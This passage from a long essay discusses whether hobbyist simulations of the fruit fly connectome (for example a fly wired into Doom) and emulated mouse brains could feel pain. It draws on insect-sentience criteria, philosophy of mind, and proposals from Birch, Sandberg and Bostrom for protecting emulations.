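A better test would put the fly in situations where the connectome and a simple script lead to different behaviour. Mixtures of sugar and bitter substances might work, because the brain model predicts how much bitterness it takes to stop a fly from feeding on sugar of a given strength, and experimenters could compare the result with real flies. Carboncopies would also compare activity inside the model with recordings from living brains. For example, flies have a ring of neurons that acts as a compass, and activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. If the same thing happened in a simulated fly that hadn't been trained to do it, it would be much harder to attribute to a body that could already walk. It would also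 partly answer the reviewer who asked how to tell a meaningful model from a meaningless one.

Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes a new connectome of a male fly that includes the ventral nerve cord, so modellers could in principle replace the ready-made walking controllers with the fly's own circuits. They would still have to work out how each motor neuron moves the muscles, which the connectome does not show.

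## Fly brains in video games: could a simulated fly be wronged?

On 3 September 2026, the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia and its partners published the connectome of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system in the journal *Cell*. Within three days, hobbyist programmers had connected it to Minecraft and to Doom, a 1993 shooting game, without waiting for anyone to figure out the fly's muscles.

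The map covers about 166,700 neurons. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports 125 million connections and calls it the largest map so far by number of neurons. Its main advantage over the 2024 map of a female brain is that it includes the ventral nerve cord. According to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, no earlier map had joined a fly's brain to its nerve cord through an intact neck. Researchers can now follow a signal from the eyes to the neurons that move the legs.

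HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) had announced the map eleven months earlier, so the data alone don't explain the sudden craze. Arie Matsliah, a Princeton researcher quoted in Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026), points to AI coding tools that can build a simulation from a few prompts. Jessica Paquette, who connected the fly to Super Mario 64, wrote that OpenAI's GPT Astra had produced all the code. In Paquette's video, Mario keeps bumping into a wall. Mark Unthank, who described the general aim as finding "the dumbest thing we can make it do", got a fly to park a car after hundreds of failed attempts.

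### What damage does to the Doom fly

Alex Wormuth, a software engineer in Oklahoma, calls his version Doomfly. According to Playground.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, the program turns each frame of the game into 3,335 brightness signals and 811 colour signals and sends them to the model's light-sensing cells. It then simulates the neurons and converts their activity into moving, turning and shooting. When an enemy hits the player's character, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons of the PPL101 type.

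In a living fly, these two cells help the fly learn what to avoid. Suppose a fly gets an electric shock while it smells something. The smell activates a small set of neurons in the mushroom body, the fly's main memory centre, and the shock makes the PPL101 cells release dopamine there. The dopamine weakens the connections from the active neurons to an output neuron called MBON11, which normally makes the fly more likely to approach. The next time the fly encounters the smell, MBON11 responds less and the fly tends to turn away.

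Doomfly imitates the last part of this process. Each hit changes the strength of some of the model's roughly 4,200 connections to MBON11, much as a slap changes the connections in a Norn's brain. Grand's team invented the Norn's punishment system, whereas Wormuth chose cells that carry punishment signals in real flies.

Business Standard's article, first published in the New York Times, instead says that killing an enemy triggers the dopamine. Wormuth's own post, quoted by Gizmodo (2026), says that damage does. The signal would be a reward in the first account and a punishment in the second, and the choice of PPL101 fits punishment. Wormuth used both reward and punishment in Stonkfly, a later project that trades bitcoin. A profit activates fifteen reward neurons, and a loss activates two neurons that respond to unpleasant stimuli, according to Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták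 egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026).

So far the Doom fly doesn't seem to have learned anything. It has killed an enemy, but Wormuth doesn't think it has learned that killing enemies is how to win. An earlier version failed tests of whether it could form a simple association. Changed connections and longer rounds would not be enough to prove learning, according to the project's documentation as reported in *Creierul unei musculițe a fost cartografiat* (Moise, 2026).

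### Why most of the flies are not really playing

Mineault, a neuroscientist, looked for the code behind the demonstrations and concluded that most of those he could check don't run a full loop from sensing to acting. The fly in Beat Saber, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music, had trained so heavily on one song that it couldn't play others, and it made little use of what it saw. Other programmers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome's own connections until the fly did what they wanted. Mineault writes that the connectome is irrelevant in such cases. The digital sphinx had shown the same problem with a worm's brain in a fly's body.

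Simulated flies have particular trouble seeing. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), a hobbyist's account of a fly model that controls a small walking machine, traces the problem to the neuron model, the same one Shiu and colleagues used. In a living fly, the cells in the first stages of vision signal through smooth changes in voltage rather than by firing. The model treats them as firing cells like all the others, so their signals die out before they get far into the brain. The neurons that should have carried visual information onwards fired 0.9 times a second whatever was in front of the camera. Wormuth's notes record a similar lack of activity in Doomfly. If no information about the screen reaches the mushroom body, the punishment can't teach the fly which scenes are dangerous.

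The hobbyist avoided the dead stages by calculating motion from the camera image and sending the result straight to the fly's motion detectors. An approaching object then made the escape neuron fire 132 times a second. The machine's motion sensors also send signals to the fly's senses of balance and leg position, a form of feedback that Doomfly and the Mario fly lack. But the brain still malfunctions. Almost any stimulus makes about 410 cells in and around the mushroom body fire 400 times a second without stopping, because neurons of this kind never tire.

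*FlyJack*, in which a simulated fly plays blackjack, doesn't run the brain model during the game. For each decision, the program replays one of five recorded simulations, and scripted animations move the legs. If running the model could hurt a fly, the harm happened when the programmer made the recordings, and playing another hand causes no further harm.

Mineault also writes that the virtual fly brains are not conscious. The missing loop means we can't treat a fly's success in a game as evidence of a mind. But it alone doesn't prove that the brains aren't conscious, since a dreaming person has experiences while sensing and doing very little. The gaps in the connectome, which Mineault describes, are more relevant to consciousness, because they mean nobody knows how closely the model's activity resembles that of a real fly's brain.

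### A fly heaven and a new prayer

Many people who saw the Doom fly called it a "Torment Nexus", according to Dawn.fi's *Banaanikärpäsen aivot opetettiin pelaamaan Doomia* (2026). The phrase comes from a joke about a technology company that proudly builds what a science fiction novel warned against. Someone else felt so sorry for the flies that they built a fly heaven with flowering meadows and endless fruit trees. Qubit, which reported this, assured readers that no conscious being was suffering in any of the projects.

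Al Bayan's *ذبابة أسيرة الإنترنت.. تلعب وتُعاقب ثم تذهب إلى العمل* compares the connectome to a map of an underground railway, which shows the lines and stations but not who is on the trains or what they feel. The comparison fits the connectome file that people download better than Doomfly, where simulated activity runs through the wiring. The article's other point is that people with a copy of a small animal's wiring sent it into battle and punished it for losing, when they could have put it in a garden. That point doesn't depend on whether the fly can feel.

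The technology writer Matt Webb had a similar feeling and tried to work out why in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (2026). He thinks the connectome is unlikely to be sentient, but that sentience comes in degrees. He gives two reasons for some moral concern. The first is that the connectome comes from a living animal, which is closer to us on this scale than a rock is, and he believes a pattern of neurons captures something essential about the fly. The second is that the connectome might become the starting point for a future sentient AI, though he calls this highly speculative.

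Neither reason shows that anyone can wrong the Doom fly now. A photograph also comes from a living animal and preserves a pattern, and a program with no interests doesn't acquire any because a later program might have them. But Webb worries mainly about what we will do with a copy of a cat or a human baby if we get used to treating a copied fly with no respect. This resembles Kant's reason for opposing cruelty to animals, and it would apply even if the fly felt nothing. Webb wants people to begin practising respect and gratitude in very small ways, but he doesn't want the experiments to stop. Downes (2026), commenting on Webb's essay, adds the examples of a copy of your nephew's connectome and then a copy of your own.

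The opposite worry is that too much concern for simulated flies could harm real ones. After Eon's announcement in March, Braathen suggested on an effective altruism forum that a fully copied fly brain should in theory feel pleasure and pain. One commenter leaned towards agreeing, but became much less confident after reading how simple the model was. The commenter also pointed out that simulations would be a huge gain for animal welfare if they replaced the billions of living flies in laboratories. This would be a gain only if living flies can suffer more than the simulated ones.

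### How strong is the evidence for pain in real flies?

In *Can insects feel pain?* (2022), Matilda Gibbons and colleagues reviewed the evidence using eight criteria. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, had developed these with another team for a 2021 report to the British government on octopuses, crabs and their relatives. No criterion proves pain, but the more of them an animal meets, the stronger the evidence. Adult flies and mosquitoes met six, which counts as strong evidence on the report's scale. Crabs had met five, and a 2022 British law recognised them as sentient.

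| Criterion | Living adult flies | Fly models in the games |
|---|---|---|
| Nerve cells that detect damage | Yes | Wiring inside the nervous system, but no living tissue to damage |
| Brain regions that combine different kinds of information | Yes | Wiring only |
| Pathways that link the two | Yes | Wiring only, and Doomfly bypasses it |
| Painkillers or the body's own chemicals alter the response | Yes | No |
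| Trade-offs between avoiding harm and gaining a reward | Yes | No evidence |
| Flexible protection of an injured part | Not shown | No |
| Learning to avoid what predicts harm | Yes | Doomfly has a learning rule, but no evidence that it works |
| Seeking painkillers when injured | Not shown | No |

The evidence for trade-offs includes a 2011 experiment by Karla Kaun and colleagues, in which flies crossed an electrified surface to reach a smell they had learned to associate with alcohol. A fixed reflex to avoid shocks would have kept them away. "Not shown" in the table means that Gibbons and colleagues found too little good evidence, not that flies had failed a fair test.

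Injury can also change a fly for a long time. Thang Khuong and colleagues reported in 2019 that flies that had lost a leg later tried to escape from temperatures that other flies tolerated, because the injury had weakened inhibition in the nerve cord. In 2024 Gibbons and colleagues found that bumblebees groomed an antenna more after the team had touched it with a hot probe. Evidence of this kind of wound-directed behaviour was missing for flies. Bees are only distant relatives of flies, but the result suggests that the gap may be due to a lack of experiments.

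Critics have long pointed to insects that seem indifferent to severe injuries. Craig Eisemann and colleagues noted in 1984 that insects keep putting weight on crushed legs, and that a locust may go on feeding while a mantis eats it. The biologist Shelley Adamo argued in 2019 that insects are unlikely to feel pain. She reasoned that small brains are under pressure to be economical, and that fairly simple circuits could produce learning and trade-offs without any feeling, as they could in a robot.

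The crushed legs are weaker evidence against pain than they seem, because an animal could feel some injuries and not others, and Khuong's flies clearly did respond to theirs. Adamo's argument is harder to answer, and it means that the six criteria can make pain in flies a serious possibility but can't settle whether flies feel it. The argument is even stronger against pain in a simulated fly, because a programmer can add a trade-off or a learning rule just to copy real flies.

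### What carries over to the model

The anatomical evidence carries over almost automatically to a fly model, because the connectome includes the mushroom bodies and the routes that lead to them. In a living fly, this anatomy matters because it shows that information about damage can reach the parts of the brain that combine it with other information. In the model, we have to check whether it does. Doomfly starts its punishment signal at the dopamine cells, so a hit in the game never passes through the neurons that detect damage. A mushroom body that gets stuck at 400 signals a second is also probably not combining much information.

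None of the evidence from drugs applies to the model. A painkiller works on a living fly by binding to receptors on its neurons, but the model has neither receptors nor the chemicals that normally act on them. A programmer could weaken the relevant connections and call this a painkiller, but the smaller response would follow directly from the programmer's choice.

A hungry fly has more reason to put up with a shock than a full one, but the basic brain model has no hunger, so it can't show this trade-off. Someone could add a hunger variable that raises the threshold for escape, as a game designer might for any puppet animal. It would be much more interesting if the variable affected only the neurons that hunger affects in real flies, and the right trade-off appeared without further adjustment.

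A fly model that doesn't simulate injury can't protect a wound or look for relief from one. Losing health points in Doom changes a number in the game, but it doesn't leave the fly's nerve cord more sensitive an hour later, as losing a leg does in a real fly.

Learning is the one behavioural criterion Doomfly might come to meet. Its learning rule has a basis in real flies, and Wormuth could test it by pairing one smell with the PPL101 signal and presenting another without it, as experimenters do with living flies. Smell would work better than sight because the visual signals get lost. But success would add only one criterion, which Tomasik's simple learning programs already meet in their own way. The case that real flies feel pain rests on several kinds of evidence in the same animal, and the game flies have almost none of that evidence except the wiring.

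### Birch's rule for doubtful cases

Birch thinks protecting an animal shouldn't have to wait for proof that it is sentient, but he wouldn't treat every conceivable mind as sentient. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he calls a being a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough for us to identify what might harm the being and design precautions. Insects meet this standard. A being that doesn't may still be an investigation priority, if further research could plausibly make it a candidate.

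Once we have a candidate, Birch asks whether a precaution is proportionate, meaning permissible in principle, adequate to reduce the risk, no more burdensome than necessary, and consistent with how we treat similar risks. He wants panels of ordinary citizens to decide this after hearing from experts, because the decision involves values as well as facts.

Birch discusses projects such as OpenWorm as a way people could create sentient software that isn't at all intelligent. He thinks that if an emulation reproduced the brain mechanisms that make the original animal a candidate for sentience, we should treat the emulation as a candidate too. This only requires us to regard it as a realistic possibility that a computer can feel, not to know whether any can.

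The game flies don't meet this condition. They copy the wiring behind those mechanisms, but there is little evidence that the mechanisms work, and even if they did, we wouldn't know which events were bad for the fly. The continuous activity in the mushroom body might be worse for it than any hit in Doom, or it might not affect the fly's welfare at all. Fly models in general do seem to be an investigation priority, because researchers are already trying to add the missing parts.

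The way we treat living flies also limits what anyone could reasonably demand of Wormuth. Laboratories give electric shocks to many living flies, and British law on animal experiments doesn't cover insects. It would be odd to forbid stimulating two simulated neurons while allowing the experiments that revealed what those neurons do. A voluntary precaution could still be proportionate if it took almost no effort. For example, Doomfly runs around the clock, and Wormuth could switch off the punishment signal whenever he isn't testing whether the fly can learn.

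Birch also argues that rules on sentient AI should anticipate future technology, since AI may improve faster than governments can respond. For flies, this could mean agreeing now on which results would call for a review. One might be a model becoming more sensitive to heat after losing a leg, without being programmed to. Another might be a model accepting a shock for food only when it was hungry. Programmers who found such a result could stop using that model in games until someone had reviewed it. The blackjack fly, which replays five recordings, could stay in use.

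## The virtual laboratory mouse: does copying a brain copy its pain?

The flies in the games copied a real animal's wiring, but there was little evidence that the copied mechanisms worked. A working copy of an animal that almost everyone thinks can feel pain would be much harder to dismiss. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, compares pinching a living mouse's tail with pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail. He writes that if the first is cruel, the same cruel impulse is present in the second.

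Sandberg described a similar scene, with a rat, in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*. He pinches a living rat's tail, and it squeals and runs off. Then he puts on virtual reality gloves, reaches into a simulated cage and pinches a simulated rat's tail. Animal research rules treat the first pinch as a serious matter, and he asks whether the second is just as bad.

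An impulse can be cruel even if nobody gets hurt, as when someone kicks a stuffed dog believing it is alive. So we still need to know whether the emulated mouse feels the pinch. We can't tell from its behaviour, because a good emulation would squeak, pull its tail away and avoid the glove next time whether or not it felt pain. Unlike a puppet animal, it would do so for the same internal reasons as a living mouse.

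### How close is an emulated mouse?

In November 2025, researchers from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle presented a simulation of a mouse's whole cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It ran on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Neulite's *Publication*, a page about the simulation software, lists 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The neurons belong to 86 connected regions, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. GeekWire (2025) reports that each neuron is modeled as a tree of hundreds of compartments, whereas the fly model represented each neuron as a single voltage. Simulating one second of activity took up to 32 seconds.

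The virtual mouse has no body, so nobody could pinch its tail. In a living mouse, the signal from a pinch passes through the spinal cord, the brainstem and the thalamus before it reaches the cortex, and the model leaves out all three. It covers about a seventh of a mouse's 70 million neurons. It also lacks neuromodulators and detailed sensory input, and the connections between its neurons never change, so it couldn't learn to avoid a pinch. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the project, told GeekWire that running a brain model on a supercomputer doesn't make the model complete or accurate.

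A true copy would also need a mouse connectome, which nobody has yet. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* gives two estimates of what one would cost. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million, human proofreading would cost $7–21 billion, and the work could take up to 17 years. The newer estimate is $100 million and about five years. Most of the saving would have to come from proofreading. Researchers can now expand brain tissue to twenty times its size, make neighbouring neurons glow in different colours, and use AI to check the tracing.

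The newer figure is ambitious because it works out at about $1.40 per neuron, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost in recent zebrafish projects at roughly $100 per neuron. They also point out that a map isn't enough. Researchers can record about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but no method has captured every signal from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. Researchers very rarely have both recordings and a wiring map from the same animal.

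Computing power is less of an obstacle. Arkhipov thinks Fugaku could hold a model of a macaque's whole brain, with 6 billion neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and researchers at Fudan University in China simulated that many in 2024. Their program ran at 1/120 of a real brain's speed, and its wiring was estimated from an MRI scan of one author's brain. It had about 600 synapses per neuron, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

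In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They used simple neurons like those in the fly model, and they too started from MRI scans, which show roughly how strongly one small block of brain tissue connects to another. The program then draws the individual connections at random within those limits. To save memory, it can recreate a synapse from a random seed each time a signal arrives. This works only because the synapses never change, which also means that no event can leave a lasting trace in the model's wiring.

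A computer can already run a network as large as a human brain, but nobody has the data to make that network a copy of a particular person's brain. If the cost of a connectome grew in proportion to the number of neurons, a human one would cost about $120 billion, compared with $100 million for a mouse. Asimov Press still finds it plausible that today's readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably within a few decades. An emulated mouse would presumably come first.

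### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument that such a mouse would feel pain is "fading qualia", which the philosopher David Chalmers published in 1995. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the hurt of a pinch. His example was seeing colours, but the argument works just as well for pain.

Suppose a brain made of silicon chips would feel nothing. A person has trapped a finger in a door, and surgeons replace their neurons one by one with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. Since each chip does what its neuron did, the person's behaviour never changes. When only chips are left, the person still shouts that they are in agony, although by our assumption they no longer feel any pain.

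The pain must have disappeared at some point during the surgery. If it vanished all at once, replacing one neuron in 86 billion made the difference between agony and nothing, which would be very strange. The surgeons could also replace that neuron a few molecules at a time, and then a few molecules would have to make that difference.

The pain might instead fade gradually. Halfway through, the person would have only a dull ache but would sincerely believe it was agony. People can be badly wrong about their own experience, but normally because they are confused, inattentive or ill, and this person would be thinking clearly. Chalmers finds this too implausible to accept, though not strictly impossible. He concludes that the pain probably wouldn't fade, so the brain of chips would feel what the original felt.

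*What Is a Mind?* presents a similar argument about larger pieces of brain. If a gadget takes over the whole causal role of one chunk, it would be absurd for the experience to change while speech, behaviour and every other mental function stayed the same. So the gadget's material can't matter. The same reasoning applies to each remaining chunk of the brain.

The argument is weaker for a mouse than for a person. It seems absurd that a clear-headed person could be wrong about being in agony, but a mouse may have no beliefs about its own pain, so its pain could fade while it went on squeaking without the mouse being wrong about anything. The argument therefore has to start with humans. If a person's pain would survive the change to chips, we would need a special reason to think that a mouse's wouldn't.

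A brain full of chips also differs from a program on a supercomputer. Chalmers addresses this in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) by continuing the replacement. He imagines tiny demons doing the neurons' work, then fewer and fewer demons sharing it, until a single demon does it all by keeping records of every neuron's state. That demon is much like a processor working through a computer's memory, and Chalmers thinks the experience would survive this change too.

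Some critics doubt that the chips could exist. Besides passing electrical signals, neurons release gases and other chemicals that spread to their neighbours, and they affect local blood flow. The philosopher Rosa Cao argued in 2022 that anything able to do all this might have to be very much like a neuron. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) reports Eric Mandelbaum's related suggestion that consciousness may depend on how brains convert information between electrical and chemical forms. A defender of Chalmers can reply that the emulation should then include the chemistry. Including it might take far more computing power, but that wouldn't show that a sufficiently detailed emulated mouse would feel nothing.

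### Would a simulated storm get anyone wet?

John Searle's objection applies however detailed the simulation is, and it has the same form as Harnad's remark about the virtual forest fire. In *Can Computers Think*, Searle argues that nobody expects a computer simulation of a storm to leave us wet, so we shouldn't expect a simulation of a mind to have mental states. He adds that if the right program is enough for a mind, the hardware shouldn't matter, and even a computer made of old beer cans and powered by windmills could have one.

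The usual reply is that simulating some processes produces real instances of them, as with copying in Tierra. A simulated calculator really adds, and a simulated chess player really plays chess, because adding and playing chess are just moving from one state to another according to certain rules. The emulated mouse has pain if pain is like addition in this respect, but not if it is like wetness. Searle's storm makes the second possibility easy to imagine but gives us no reason to favor it.

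Wetness is easier to check for than pain. The simulated storm lacks water, as anyone can confirm by touching the floor. The emulated mouse already reproduces everything we can check, including the squeak, the learning and the brain activity, so Searle has to say that it lacks something else, which he calls the brain's causal powers. He allows that some other material might have the same powers, but he doesn't say what they are or how to test for them.

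In HedWeb's *Objections*, the philosopher David Pearce raises a third possibility, that a copy's experiences might differ in kind from the original's. The emulated mouse could then squeak and run away without feeling what we would call pain, or while feeling something worse.

### Does the answer depend on the computer?

Integrated information theory gives a more precise reason for doubt because it includes a mathematical measure of consciousness. The measure depends on how strongly the parts of a physical system constrain one another's past and future states, and how much of that constraint would be lost if the system were cut in two. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains that only a system that can't be divided without such a loss counts as a conscious whole.

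An ordinary computer would fail this test. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), it would probably count as many separate parts, each with little causal structure of its own, whatever program it ran. The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, the theory's most prominent advocates, therefore believe that even a perfect simulation of a human brain on such a computer would experience nothing.

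In 2024, Graham Findlay and colleagues compared a tiny network of on/off units with a basic computer that simulated it exactly. By the theory's mathematics, the network was a single whole but the computer split into separate parts, even though both did the same thing. The computer was still split when it simulated something else.

According to the theory, a silicon brain would be conscious if its physical parts affected one another much as neurons do. Pinching the virtual mouse's tail could therefore be harmless on Fugaku but cruel on a machine wired like a brain, even if the mouse behaved identically on both. Someone who accepted the theory could agree with Chalmers about the chips but not about the single demon.

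But no observation of the mouse's behaviour could confirm this. Adrien Doerig and colleagues raised a similar objection in 2019, showing that a network with feedback loops can always be replaced, over a limited time, by one without loops that gives the same outputs. According to the theory, only the network with loops is conscious, but any experiment that relies on what subjects say or do would give the same result for both. Defenders answer that we should test the theory on humans, who know that they are conscious, and then apply it to machines.

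The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that, under the theory, a large enough grid of simple logic gates would be more conscious than a human being, and Tononi accepted this. Anyone who finds that unbelievable has less reason to trust the theory's conclusion that the mouse on Fugaku feels nothing.

### Does pain need a living body?

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that consciousness probably depends on being alive. We can separate a computer's program from the machine that runs it, but Seth argues that a brain has no such division, because a neuron's signalling is bound up with keeping the cell alive. He also thinks that emotions and other basic feelings come from the predictions the brain makes about the state of its body to keep it within the narrow limits needed for survival.

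This applies especially well to pain. A pinched tail matters to a living mouse because injury threatens its life, and every cell in its brain depends on the body's supply of blood and oxygen. Injury poses no such threat to the emulated mouse, because the computer running it uses the same amount of electricity whether the mouse eats or starves.

We could give the emulation a simulated body with a heart, blood sugar and an immune system that it had to regulate. Seth would say that a simulated metabolism doesn't metabolise anything, just as Searle's simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. A stronger reply is that a living mouse's body affects its brain through nerve signals, hormones and the supply of oxygen and sugar. If the emulation reproduces all these effects on every neuron, its brain will behave as if the body were alive. If pain still requires life, then life must contribute something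 to pain that makes no difference to what any neuron does.

Seth can accept that by saying that being alive is part of what feeling is, not an extra influence on the neurons. But then he must also allow that someone whose brain works normally could be completely wrong about being in pain, which Chalmers finds very hard to believe.

All three objections imply that two systems could do exactly the same things while only one felt anything. Searle, Tononi and Seth accept this, but Chalmers thinks it is too implausible, so the dispute is about which conclusion is harder to believe.

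In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says he hopes a human emulation could help, because we could ask it whether it was conscious and in pain. But a faithful emulation would say yes on every one of these theories, since it would reproduce whatever makes the original person say yes. The philosopher Susan Schneider has suggested replacing part of a living person's brain with a chip to see whether any experience disappears. This test has the same weakness, because if the chip works properly, the person will report no change whether or not any experience has disappeared. A reported change may only mean that the chip is faulty.

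### Treating the copy like the original

Sandberg proposes that, without waiting for an answer, we assume every emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, which quotes this, takes it to mean that hurting a virtual animal would be just as wrong as hurting a real one. But Sandberg writes "could have", so he is recommending a precaution, not claiming that the emulated mouse feels pain.

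The principle is easier to apply than most rules for minds that may not be conscious, because it relies on our existing rules for mice rather than a theory of consciousness. If a laboratory must have a good reason to pinch a living mouse and must give it a painkiller, the same requirements apply to an emulated mouse. An emulated worm would get as little protection as a living one, which is almost none.

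It is also limited to copies, so it doesn't help us judge a Norn or any other creature with no original. Even for a copy, Sandberg allows exceptions if there is evidence that it differs from the original in a way that matters.

### A poor copy

Sandberg told Ars Technica what might count as such evidence. If the electrical activity in an emulated brain looked nothing like a real animal's, the copy would clearly be a bad one. If it looked like an epileptic seizure, the emulation would probably be unconscious, but he would start to worry, because real brains have seizures too.

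Large simulations already show why this test isn't enough. Feng and colleagues ran their human-sized model in a normal version and an epilepsy version. In the brain region that handles touch, neurons fired steadily and evenly in the normal version, and more irregularly and in clusters in the epilepsy version. But the program chose the model's connections at random, so a resemblance to real brain activity is very weak evidence that the model can do anything a brain does. The Fugaku mouse models individual neurons better, but it lacks most of the pathway for pain. It would be premature to apply the principle to either model because, like Birch's rule for emulations, it makes most sense once there is evidence that the copied mechanisms work.

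A partly accurate copy is more worrying, because its errors can increase suffering as well as prevent it. In living mammals, pathways from the brainstem reduce pain, partly by releasing the body's own opioids. An emulation with working pain circuits but no opioids might feel more pain than a real mouse. In Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues more broadly that he expects the first conscious machines to have serious mental deficits and to suffer from them, with nobody to represent them on an ethics committee.

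The principle could become very demanding for human emulations. Sandberg argues that if we may not let a brain-damaged person die, we may not switch off a damaged emulation either. We could end up caring for many of them with no realistic hope of a cure. A damaged mouse emulation is an easier case, because laboratories already kill living mice that are in severe pain and won't recover.

### A copy with its pain removed

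Sandberg's favourite precaution is a virtual painkiller. Real painkillers have side effects and may not work completely, but a programmer could leave out the signals that correspond to pain.

To do this, researchers would need to identify those signals. In 2019 Gregory Corder and colleagues found a group of neurons in the amygdala of living mice that seems to make pain unpleasant. When the team silenced these neurons, the mice still pulled a paw away from something painful, but they spent less time licking the paw or trying to escape. An emulated mouse with these neurons switched off might therefore look hurt when someone pinched its tail but not mind very much. A programmer could also make the opposite mistake of deleting only the reflex, which would leave a mouse that suffered while keeping still.

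We can apply Sandberg's principle to this case by comparing the emulation with a living mouse under the same treatment. We would treat the emulation like a mouse on an excellent painkiller, which may still be frightened, hungry or bored. In the talk that Gizmodo covered, Sandberg warned that simple virtual environments might be too dull for the animals.

The painless mouse would also be useless for some research, such as testing new treatments for chronic pain. And scientists would have to hurt living mice to find out whether the emulation's pain circuits were accurate. Sandberg acknowledges more generally that accurate virtual animals will probably require more experiments on real ones.

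### A copy that someone pauses, restores or deletes

An emulated mouse, unlike a living one, could be paused and resumed a year later. The computer would store the mouse's state, and the next step would follow as if there had been no pause. Pausing therefore seems harmless in itself, and it would be a good way to interrupt a painful experiment while someone decided what to do.

At Fugaku's speed, a ten-second pinch would take more than five minutes to simulate. On a functionalist view, the mouse would still feel ten seconds of pain, because its brain would go through the same states in the same order. Running the simulation slowly is like pausing it very briefly after every step. Pearce disagrees about extreme cases, because he thinks a computation that takes millennia wouldn't feel the same as one that takes milliseconds.

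Restoring a backup raises a more serious problem. Suppose a researcher pinches the mouse's tail for an hour and then restores the mouse from a backup made before the experiment. The restored mouse has no injury, no memory of the pinch and no fear of the researcher's glove. But if the mouse can feel pain, it was in pain for an hour, and restoring the backup doesn't change that. We wouldn't excuse a surgeon who operated without an anaesthetic and then gave the patient a drug to erase the memory.

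Restoring an emulation from a backup makes its death less bad. Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad for several connected reasons, including the suffering it may involve and the permanent end of experience and identity. If someone destroys an emulation and restores it from yesterday's backup, it loses only a day, which Sandberg calls a partial death. In *What Does Artificial Life Tell Us About Death?*, Gershenson (2018) describes death as the irreversible loss of a living thing's organisation and asks whether something we can recreate with the same organisation ever died. On this definition, a mouse whose file still exists isn't dead, though this seems to do the mouse no good if nobody ever runs the file again.

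Deleting the last copy of a virtual mouse is the closest equivalent to killing a living one. Under Sandberg's principle, a laboratory could do this painlessly at the end of an experiment, because it kills living mice the same way. Anyone who objects to killing laboratory mice could object to deletion for the same reasons, and could add that storing a file costs much less than feeding a mouse.

Unlike a living mouse, an emulated mouse could be copied, so a laboratory could run a thousand copies of it through the same painful test. If all the copies started in the same state and received the same inputs, they would have the same experience. Bostrom argued in 2006 that running a brain twice produces twice as much experience, even if the two runs are identical. If he is right, a thousand identical runs could be a thousand times as bad as one, although the researchers would learn nothing new after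 the first.

### Who would protect an emulated mouse?

Most proposals for protecting emulated animals start from the rules for living ones. Bostrom describes the British system, in which experiments on living vertebrates require licences for the project, the people and the establishment. Applicants must weigh the expected benefits against the harms, and every licensed establishment has an ethical review body. An emulated mouse would fall outside these rules because it isn't a living vertebrate.

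Researchers must also follow the "three Rs", which Bostrom suggests adapting for some digital minds. For an emulated mouse they might work like this:

- **Replacement** would mean using a model with less of a brain whenever it could answer the question. A study of how a drug affects heart muscle doesn't need a working pain pathway.
- **Reduction** would mean limiting the number of runs and the simulated time spent in pain, since the number of mice means little when copying is free. Laboratories could also share recordings of a painful run so that nobody had to repeat it.
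- **Refinement** would include virtual painkillers, a more interesting cage and an automatic pause when activity in the pain circuits passed a set limit.

The first R, replacement, can also favour using emulated mice, because they can replace living ones. Sandberg (2015), in *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, calls a perfect emulation the ideal laboratory animal and asks whether an experiment that is too painful for a real mouse is also too painful for the copy. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that emulated mice can suffer. Replacing 1,000 living mice with 1,000 emulated ones would then cut the expected suffering by 90%. But if emulations cost so little that the laboratory ran 100,000 of them, the expected suffering would be ten times the original level. Sandberg's principle covers only how to treat each mouse, so we would need a separate limit on how many to run.

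Bostrom uses a story about two pest exterminators to answer people who think all this is too uncertain to act on. They have sealed a building and are about to fill it with poisonous gas when one of them hears what might be knocking. It would be reckless to carry on just because it might have been the wind. The story is a good argument for precautions that take little effort, such as virtual painkillers. It is less persuasive for more demanding ones, because the exterminators can open the door and look, whereas nobody knows how to check whether an emulated mouse feels anything.

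Chomanski is more concerned with who would enforce the rules. An emulated animal would be extremely vulnerable, because it would depend for everything it needs on people who were free to withhold it. He compares creating one to accepting a genie's offer to save stray kittens and puppies that would otherwise die before they could feel anything. We should accept if everyone who adopted them would treat them well, and refuse if everyone would torture them. Since real people are somewhere in between, he thinks the right choice depends on whether our institutions can give selfish people a reason to behave well.

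Chomanski doubts that existing safeguards would protect emulations. There is little solid evidence that ethics review boards protect research subjects. The US Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most, although federally funded laboratories must follow a separate policy that includes mice. Some scholars think the authorities don't enforce the Act properly even for the animals it covers. For emulated humans, Chomanski prefers competing protection companies that the emulations would pay from their own earnings, but a mouse can't earn money or sign a contract.

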